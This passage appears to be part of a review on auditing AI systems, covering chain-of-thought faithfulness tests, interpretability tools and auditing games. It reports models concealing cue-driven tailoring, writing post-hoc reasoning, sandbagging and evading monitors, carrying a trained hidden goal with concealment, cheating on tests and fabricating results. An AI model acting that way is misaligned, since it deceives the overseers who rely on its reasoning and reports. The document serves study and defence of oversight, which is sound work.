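### Cues that arrive through tools

AI agents read emails, notes and search results as well as the user's question, and any of these can contain a cue. For *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in August, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model has some information about the user's politics.

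The researchers varied whether the cue appeared in the user's message or in a tool result, and whether it stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. They then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is stricter than requiring a mention of the preference, since a model can write that the user is conservative without writing that it will argue the conservative side.

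They combined the results into one rate:

unrecorded adoption = *C* × (1 − *V*)

*C* is the share of answers that match the cued preference, and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. If half of a model's answers match the cue and the reasoning for 80% of those records the decision, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 10%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap in *V* between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

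In some of these cases, the answer may have matched the cue by chance. Gema and colleagues cued each scenario in both directions, and across the models 43% to 58% of answers matched the cue. A model that ignored the cue and picked a side at random would match it about half the time. The researchers tried to limit this problem by counting only scenarios in which the model took no firm side when given no cue. Part of the gap could still arise because tool outputs affect the models' answers less, not because the models conceal that effect. Even so, the result gives auditors of AI agents a good reason to plant cues in documents as well as in the question.

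### Asking the question in reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no, on the grounds that the comparison isn't meaningful for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

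The model was apparently biased towards answering "no" and produced arguments to fit. If so, it answered the river question correctly for the wrong reason, even though the geography it gave was accurate, and only asking the question in reverse revealed this.

The researchers used 4,834 pairs and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much better on one version than the other, leaned towards yes or no on similar questions, and made errors in the direction of that lean. The rates, all for models that are now old, were 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

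Ambiguous questions can produce the same pattern. Earlier versions of the study, which filtered out ambiguity less strictly, gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates are hard to distinguish from zero. Rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls. But in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the models changed their argument without changing their facts, which a difference in recall can't explain.

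A supervisor can use this test whenever a question has a logical opposite. For example, a bank could ask a model whether applicant A is a greater risk than applicant B, then whether B is a greater risk than A. The test wouldn't catch a model that relied on the same proxy both times, because its answers would be consistent.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Between 9.9% and 43.1% of these answers, depending on the model, relied on an illogical step that the model presented as sound. They conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

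### Deleting steps

Another approach tests whether the answer depends on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the answer stopped changing early, they took this as a sign that the remaining reasoning was post-hoc.

A later version removes one step at a time and measures how far the model's confidence moves:

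*F* = (1/*T*) Σ |*P*(*a* | all steps) − *P*(*a* | all steps except *i*)|

*T* is the number of steps, *a* is the model's answer, and *P* is the probability the model assigns to *a* after reading the steps. A high *F* means the answer depends on the text, so the metric's users treat it as a sign of faithful reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues checked this metric and several others against human judgement. They used *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of chains of thought that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The questions cover logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biology. They sorted 1,303 labelled cases by whether the answer was right.

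| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

The 107 unfaithful cases with right answers are the post-hoc ones. Most of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers, so a metric could look useful just because it tends to spot mistakes. Flagging every wrong answer would catch 69% of the unfaithful cases but also flag 29% of the faithful ones. In the subset with data for every metric, this rule had an AUROC of about 0.70, higher than any of the metrics. The researchers therefore scored right and wrong answers separately.

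They also tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge. It read each question and chain of thought, without the correct answer, and rated how unfaithful the reasoning seemed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | AUROC, right answers | AUROC, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Changes in the answer as steps are added, reversed | 0.659 | 0.481 |
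| Number of steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Total number of steps | 0.622 | 0.547 |

The simple metrics' scores of 0.63 to 0.67 on right answers overstate how well they work. Two of them scored that well only after the researchers saw that they did worse than guessing and reversed them. The count of unsupported steps mostly measured the length of the reasoning, since counting all the steps worked about as well and the share of steps that lacked support did no better than chance.

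### Why step removal points the wrong way

The step-removal metric scored 0.333 on correct answers, so it usually rated post-hoc reasoning as more faithful than reasoning that had produced the answer. Angdembay and colleagues think this is because a model that can solve a problem doesn't need every step it writes.

Suppose two models each write three steps and give the correct answer a probability of 0.95. The first can really solve the problem, so if someone deletes a step, it works out the missing part again. The second can't solve it and wrote its steps to fit an answer from elsewhere. (These figures are invented.)

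| | Without step 1 | Without step 2 | Without step 3 | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve the problem | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Can't solve the problem | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The second model scores better on the metric because that model depends heavily on its text. Among right answers in the real data, the average score was 0.230 for faithful reasoning and 0.405 for post-hoc reasoning.

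The same reversal appeared when the researchers used hints to create post-hoc reasoning. Step removal scored 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open model. This is weaker support than it seems, because the faithful examples came from problems the models had solved unaided and the post-hoc ones from problems they had first got wrong. Given that difference, the explanation almost guarantees the result.

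*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with a strong belief about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when their belief was weak. If an answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model may therefore just have been sure of it. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, but this alone doesn't make their reasoning more faithful or a complete account of why they gave their answers.

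### How far these results can be trusted

Angdembay and colleagues studied small or old models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, with a single untuned prompt. A current model might be a better judge, but current models might also write post-hoc reasoning that is harder to recognise.

The judge's drop from 0.830 to 0.679 on wrong answers is partly due to subject matter. Answers to difficult biology questions made up 29% of the wrong answers and 1.5% of the right ones. Comparing right and wrong answers within each subject reduces the average drop from 0.15 to 0.11. In algebra, the judge's score fell only from 0.905 to 0.880, perhaps because a judge can check the working. On wrong answers about common misconceptions, it scored only 0.604.

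The human labels are also uncertain. The annotators probably knew which answers were right, which may have influenced how they judged the reasoning. The number of post-hoc cases also depends on the version of the benchmark. The original paper reported 185 among 790 right answers (23%), while the release that Angdembay and colleagues used has 107 among 789 (14%).

### What an AUROC of 0.83 means in use

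The share of a judge's warnings that are right depends on where the supervisor sets the threshold for a warning and on how common post-hoc reasoning is. A supervisor can't work out that share from an AUROC alone, even a fairly high one such as 0.83.

With an AUROC of 0.83, the judge would catch 75% of post-hoc cases and wrongly flag 25% of faithful ones if the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold is halfway between their peaks. At the rate in the data that Angdembay and colleagues used (107 of 789), 136 of 1,000 right answers would have post-hoc reasoning. The judge would flag 102 of these and miss 34. It would also flag 216 of the 864 faithful cases, so only about a third of its 318 flags would be correct.

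The proportion changes with the number of post-hoc cases.

| Post-hoc cases in 1,000 right answers | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 245 | 6% |
| 136 | 102 | 216 | 32% |
| 234 (the rate in the original paper) | about 176 | about 192 | 48% |

A stricter threshold helps somewhat. If the supervisor accepts false alarms in only 5% of faithful cases, the same bell curves imply that the judge will catch about 38% of post-hoc ones. With 136 post-hoc cases, the judge would correctly flag 52 and wrongly flag 43 faithful cases. More than half of the flags would be correct, but the judge would miss 84 post-hoc cases.

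These numbers make the judge useful for deciding what to examine next. At the original threshold, 32% of flagged answers involve post-hoc reasoning, compared with 5% of unflagged answers and 14% overall. Rejecting every flagged answer would discard about two sound answers for each bad one. A supervisor could instead repeat the flagged questions with a suspected cue removed, which takes more work but gives better evidence.

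The supervisor often won't know which answers are right, so the judge's errors on wrong answers mix with its errors on right ones. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.679 corresponds to catching about 63% of unfaithful cases while wrongly flagging 37% of faithful ones.

### Why the text may still be worth reading

The hint test uses cues that a model can follow with almost no thought, such as a remark that the answer is C, so the model doesn't need to write about them. But a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next word, so it has to use the text it has already written to do a long calculation. If a task is hard enough, a model may be unable to complete it without writing down at least some of its real reasoning.

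METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it fails tests of faithfulness. Young attributes a similar argument to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a perfect record of the computation from text that correlates with behaviour a supervisor cares about. That correlation may be enough to catch misconduct. A supervisor doesn't need an account of every influence on an AI agent if its written plans reliably show when it is going to delete a file without permission.

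How hard a task must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on how much the model can work out without writing. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this with filler tokens, which are extra text that contains no working. With filler, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 61.7% to 91.7%, so it evidently used the extra computation for reasoning that never appeared in the text. A selection effect in how the researchers had to run the test may have inflated this model's result. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0%, while GPT-5.2 improved by only 3 points on arithmetic and did slightly worse on multiplication.

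OpenAI measures monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested the model both under ordinary conditions and while encouraging it to evade monitors. When encouraged, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

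OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument that models have to put their reasoning into words on hard tasks. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline under OpenAI's standard tests isn't confined to short outputs. Failing to find hidden reasoning is also weak evidence that there is none, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about its alignment tests. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

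Penalising a model during training for what its written reasoning reveals can make that reasoning less revealing, although *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training aimed at monitorability could substantially restore it.

### Auditing without a known answer

Supervisors often have to judge reasoning without knowing the correct answer. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes an audit that works without it. A second language model reads the first model's reasoning and checks whether the steps support the conclusion, whether each claim has evidence, whether the reasoning considers alternatives, and whether it uses the right kind of evidence for a causal claim. The auditor reports any problems, and the first model tries again.

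In one example, a user had suggested that the answer to an arithmetic problem was 50. Llama 3.3 70B calculated 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 to agree with the user. When the auditor pointed out that its working didn't match its answer, the model changed the answer to 45. The auditor could see the contradiction in the text without knowing the correct answer.

Chang and Geng tested such an audit on 500 school arithmetic problems with misleading hints. The hints reduced Llama's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the audit raised it to 96.6%. All six models improved when the auditor was firm. A gentler auditor could introduce errors. In one case, it suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have missed a setup fee that would explain the user's figure. The model had already calculated the correct amount, but it then added the fee, which wasn't in the problem.

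Causal questions were much harder. In 1,000 cases designed to make models mistake correlation for causation, the auditor detected 77% to 91% of errors, depending on the model. The models failed to correct about half of the detected errors, and after criticism they abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers. GPT-4o became slightly less accurate overall.

The choice of judge could also reverse the verdict on a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to criticism appeared to produce a net gain of 30 correct answers when GPT-4o judged them, but a net loss of 11 when the stronger GPT-5.2 did. A supervisor who uses only a weak judge may therefore get false reassurance.

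In 51 of the causal cases, no form of criticism helped any of the models. Their reasoning was orderly and supported the conclusion, but both were biased in the same way, so the auditor had no contradiction to point to. Llama's derivation of B in the algebra problem could pass the same audit, because the user's remark, which may well have produced the answer, does not appear in the reasoning.

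## Examining the computations inside a model

If the user's remark led Llama to derive B, the remark must have changed the computations inside the network. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for such changes directly.

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and passes them on. In a language model, every layer produces a list of activations, often thousands long, for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can record all of these activations, but they have no labels, and most individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. The main tools for interpreting activations are probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing.

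### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on another model's activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines it as "a freshly fitted linear decoder". To find out whether an X-ray model's activations reveal which hospital an image came from, an auditor could:

1. run the model on X-rays from two known hospitals and record the activations at one layer
2. fit a logistic regression, as in the lending example, but with the activations as inputs and the hospital as the thing to predict
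3. test the regression on new X-rays from both hospitals.

A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but the model may not use it, as Brown and colleagues found with patients' age. Suppose a model has only two activations, one for cloudy lungs and one for the scanner, and its pneumonia score is three times the first. A probe could identify the scanner perfectly from the second activation, even though that activation has no effect on the score.

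An auditor can check for this by removing what the probe found and letting the rest of the network run:

*h′* = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the probe's list of weights scaled to length 1, and *w* · *h* is how far the activations point in the direction of *w*. This is an intervention test inside the network. In the example, the score wouldn't change, so the auditor could conclude that the model ignores the scanner.

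Probes can rely on proxies too. An auditor who wants to detect post-hoc reasoning might create examples by telling the model that a professor believes the answer is C. A probe trained on these could score perfectly by detecting mentions of a professor, and then miss post-hoc reasoning in ordinary conversations. The auditor therefore needs test cases built in other ways, preferably including some from ordinary conversations, though it is hard to know what produced the model's answer in those.

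When a probe is itself the classifier, whatever it learned is what it uses. The research group bit-ml takes advantage of this in BEE, a tool that looks for shortcuts in image classification. BEE takes embeddings, the lists of numbers that an already trained model produces for images and words, and trains a linear classifier on them. Each class's weights start out equal to the embedding of its name, such as "waterbird", so any later movement shows what the training data rewarded. BEE then scores how closely the weights of class *k* match a concept *c* that shouldn't define the class:

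spuriousness(*k*, *c*) = *s*(*k*, *c*) − the largest *s*(*j*, *c*) for any other class *j*

*s* is the similarity between a class's trained weights and the concept's embedding. If "lake" has a similarity of 0.30 to waterbirds and 0.10 to landbirds (invented figures), its score is the difference, 0.20. An auditor can then add lakes to pictures and check whether the predictions change, as bit-ml did with other objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

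BEE needs no pictures in which the proxy and the class disagree. But it can only find proxies among the concepts it compares.

### Sparse autoencoders

With an ordinary probe, somebody has to decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into parts without being told what the parts are. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the split as

*x* = *f₁v₁* + *f₂v₂* + … + *b* + *ε*

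where *x* is the list of activations, each *v* is a fixed direction called a feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, *b* is a constant and *ε* is whatever the features fail to capture. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many features as there were activations, but only a few features were active at once.

Training penalises both the autoencoder's reconstruction error and the total strength of its active features. For instance, the activations (3, 4) could be 3 units of a feature pointing along (1, 0) plus 4 units of one pointing along (0, 1), or 5 units of a single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are exact, but their total strengths are 7 and 5, so the single feature incurs a smaller penalty. If a concept in the text regularly produces activations in that direction, the autoencoder will tend to learn a separate feature for it.

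People label a feature after training, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not anyone can understand the features. A label can also describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to, so it may be wrong on new data.

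### Removing gender from a job classifier

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to predict profession from short biographies. All the professors were male and all the nurses were female, so the classifier could use gender as a proxy for profession and be right on every training example. They used sparse autoencoders to repair the classifier.

Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

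1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy. The effect of a feature is *m*(*x* with the feature set to zero) − *m*(*x*), where *m* is a measure of the output. The researchers approximated this with integrated gradients, because switching off every feature in turn would take too long.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
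3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier a little more on the same data.

The first step produced 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women, and switched off all 55. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

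| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column shows how often the classifier answers "professor" for men and "nurse" for women, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. Because the groups are equal in size, the first row implies that the original classifier correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and further training, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data.

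The features were essential, because the researchers could interpret hardly any of the individual neurons they tried to inspect instead. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works without knowing the proxy in advance, but the people judging the features had designed the experiment and knew that the proxy was gender. Someone reviewing an unfamiliar task might not recognise an irrelevant feature as easily. Pythia-70M is tiny by current standards, yet the autoencoders left 1–15% of the variance in its activations unexplained. A reviewer would not see a proxy in that remainder.

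### Tracing a circuit

A list of features doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. Circuit tracing maps the connections. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in 2024. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses readable features in place of many of its neurons. This one had 30 million features.
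2. Run a prompt through it, adding a correction wherever its activations differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and discard the weak connections.
4. Label the remaining features and group those with similar meanings.
5. Switch groups off, or replace them with others, in the original model and check whether its output changes as the map predicts.

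The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. It had evidently computed the state as an intermediate step, although the map also included a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

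The fifth step turns the map into evidence. Until then, the map is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model could produce the same outputs by a different route. Šekrst and Geld accept the Dallas test as about the best available, because the final answer comes from the original model. They add that the features still belong to the replacement, which may divide up the computation differently.

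### Addition and a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the 6 and the 9 to compute that the sum ended in 5. The model correctly answered 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign of that method in the map. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and appear to add them by a kind of rotation rather than by the schoolbook method.

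The model therefore reached 95 by a sound method but explained it falsely. A supervisor has more reason to worry about a second case, in which the model had to multiply cos(23423) by 5 but couldn't calculate the cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and suggested that the answer was 4.

The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The map showed that it had got there by working backwards from the user's answer. Switching off the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. (The cosine is actually about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.)

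For comparison, the researchers gave the model a problem that depended on the square root of 64, which it can calculate. It answered correctly whatever hint the user gave, and the map showed a real calculation. Changing the hint would have distinguished the two cases without access to the model's internals. But the map also shows how the hint became a written step, which a change in the answer can't reveal.

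These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method copies the original model's attention patterns, which control what information moves between tokens, without explaining them, so it couldn't show why the model attended to the hint. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find, unlike an auditor who starts without one.

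They reply that the examples are meant to prove that certain mechanisms exist, not to measure how common those mechanisms are, and that they confirmed the maps by intervening in the original model. That is a fair defence of the individual findings. But if a supervisor traces an answer and finds nothing suspicious, the method may have missed the reason the model gave that answer.

### The 2025 auditing game

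Researchers can test auditors by planting a flaw in a model, much as Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps. In an auditing game, the auditors don't know what the flaw is.

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

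The model also began to act on biases it had not been trained to show. For example, when someone asked for a list of top law schools, it gave a good list and then often advised them to call the emergency services if they ever witnessed a crime. It had evidently learned the general goal and not just the 47 biases it was trained to show.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three of them discovered the goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model.

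There were too few teams to show how much the internal access contributed, and the training data may have mattered more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier successes with this model depended crucially on access to its training data. In a 2025 follow-up, Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by leading the agents to incriminating documents.

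Once Lindsey and colleagues knew about the flaw, they could trace its effects. One feature represented the reward-model biases from the study. It was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one when they presented the same 100 sentences outside a chat.

Switching off this and related features reduced the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse about the task after a poem from about 48% to 12%. In the law school example, the researchers sampled 50 continuations from the point where the list ended. The share that mentioned the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that included a reminder to vote fell from 56% to zero.

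The habit of adding chocolate to recipes, by contrast, depended mostly on a direct connection from cooking to chocolate and only weakly on the hidden goal. An auditor who found that connection could have explained the habit and still missed the goal.

### AuditBench

A human team can search a model for a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 models to examine. They made the models by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned from documents describing the behaviour and half from conversations demonstrating it. Within each half, some models then received weaker training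 against confessing and the others received stronger training.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Investigator's tools | Access to activations? | Successful runs |
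|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text from many varied openings | No | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's side of many conversations | No | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus completing many replies that someone else has begun | No | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. In each, a second AI model wrote varied prompts. The same techniques barely helped when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

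On average, five tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. They made little difference on models trained on demonstrations and lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points after the stronger concealment training.

The agent sometimes missed a planted behaviour even when it had useful evidence. One such behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that fits only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In other runs, a misleading tool distracted it from questions that would have worked. For example, the "honesty" tool made models claim to have faults they didn't have.

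Sheshadri and colleagues reply that tools need a lot of refinement before an agent can use them, and that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their case studies offer some support. On one set of models hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that had no access to the models' internals.

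The ranking also depends on the model's flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game from 2025 in which auditors couldn't identify the models that deliberately underperformed on tests just by querying them. A model that hides its ability when questioned may require a different kind of audit from one that flatters everyone.

The success rates don't measure how often an audit would report a flaw in a sound model. The agent must make ten predictions, so it cannot report that it found nothing, and even a successful run may include nine wrong predictions. A supervisor deciding whether to approve a model would also need results from models with no planted flaw.

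Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Earlier research found that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and varied the training methods partly to avoid drawing conclusions from one easy type of target. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type a natural flaw would resemble most.

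### Describing activations in words

Newer tools use one language model to describe another's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about these activations, such as what secret word the other model is concealing. The trained model beat the earlier tools for examining a model's internals that it was compared with on every secret-keeping test. When given only the difference between a model's activations on a harmless prompt before and after training on risky financial advice, it could identify the subject of the training.

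However, the wording of a question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles confidently made up explanations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that specialised training can also make an oracle worse at detecting particular concepts.

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without being asked a question. It consists of two language models. One turns a list of activations *h* into a short text *z*, and the other tries to reconstruct *h* from the text alone. Training rewards both for reducing the error:

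error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

Here *ĥ*(*z*) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built these tools for three Claude models, and the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of the model's internal computations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and circuit tracing supported this. Someone who checked only the answer would have assumed that the calculator had worked.

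The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means.

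They also returned to the model from the 2025 game. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the hidden goal without seeing any of the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general data didn't help. But the researchers chose a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found the biases. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the biases but not reward models. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

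The best figures on false alarms come from a different task, detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested. The tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests. Because the sample is small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a tool that describes a model's activations in words to look for fabrication in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave the model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete and kept the cases where it invented a result. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". About 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts wrongly indicated fabrication. At that rate, an auditor who reads 50 descriptions per transcript would see at least one false alarm in about 40% of honest transcripts,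 if the errors are independent.

### Do the descriptions explain the decision?

A false description can still be good enough to reconstruct the activations. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training checks only whether the text identifies the activations, as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another objection, that the tool may just guess the model's input text and restate it.

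Descriptions of a model's activations can't only be restating the text it read. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), copies of a model were trained to conceal a word. For most copies, descriptions of how their activations differed from the original model's revealed the word. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts about writers, such as their native language. Under almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the writers' text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was already far more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions could add less.

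Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of a model's activations to address doubts about whether the descriptions were true. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, the model had been choosing even numbers because its instructions showed that they earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often.

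Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations affect the output but doubt that the experiments establish what the activations represent, since a belief about rewards and a simple tendency to follow the instructions could respond to the edit in the same way. A supervisor who only wants to know whether the reward influenced the choice can leave that question open, but it matters more for predicting what the model will do under different instructions.

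Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the tool could help show that a hint had caused a wrong answer, which is much closer to a supervisor's concern. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they repeated it without the misleading mark. The mark had caused the error if the model now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. They collected 438 cases of each kind and had another model try to tell the two kinds apart using descriptions of the activations.

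Performance on this test improved early in training, then levelled off. None of their changes to the tool helped, though the same changes raised scores on most other tests. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They also cite 2026 research in which several tools that examine a model's internals, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor who can run the model can test this directly by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes.

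## What becomes harder when the system under audit is an advanced AI

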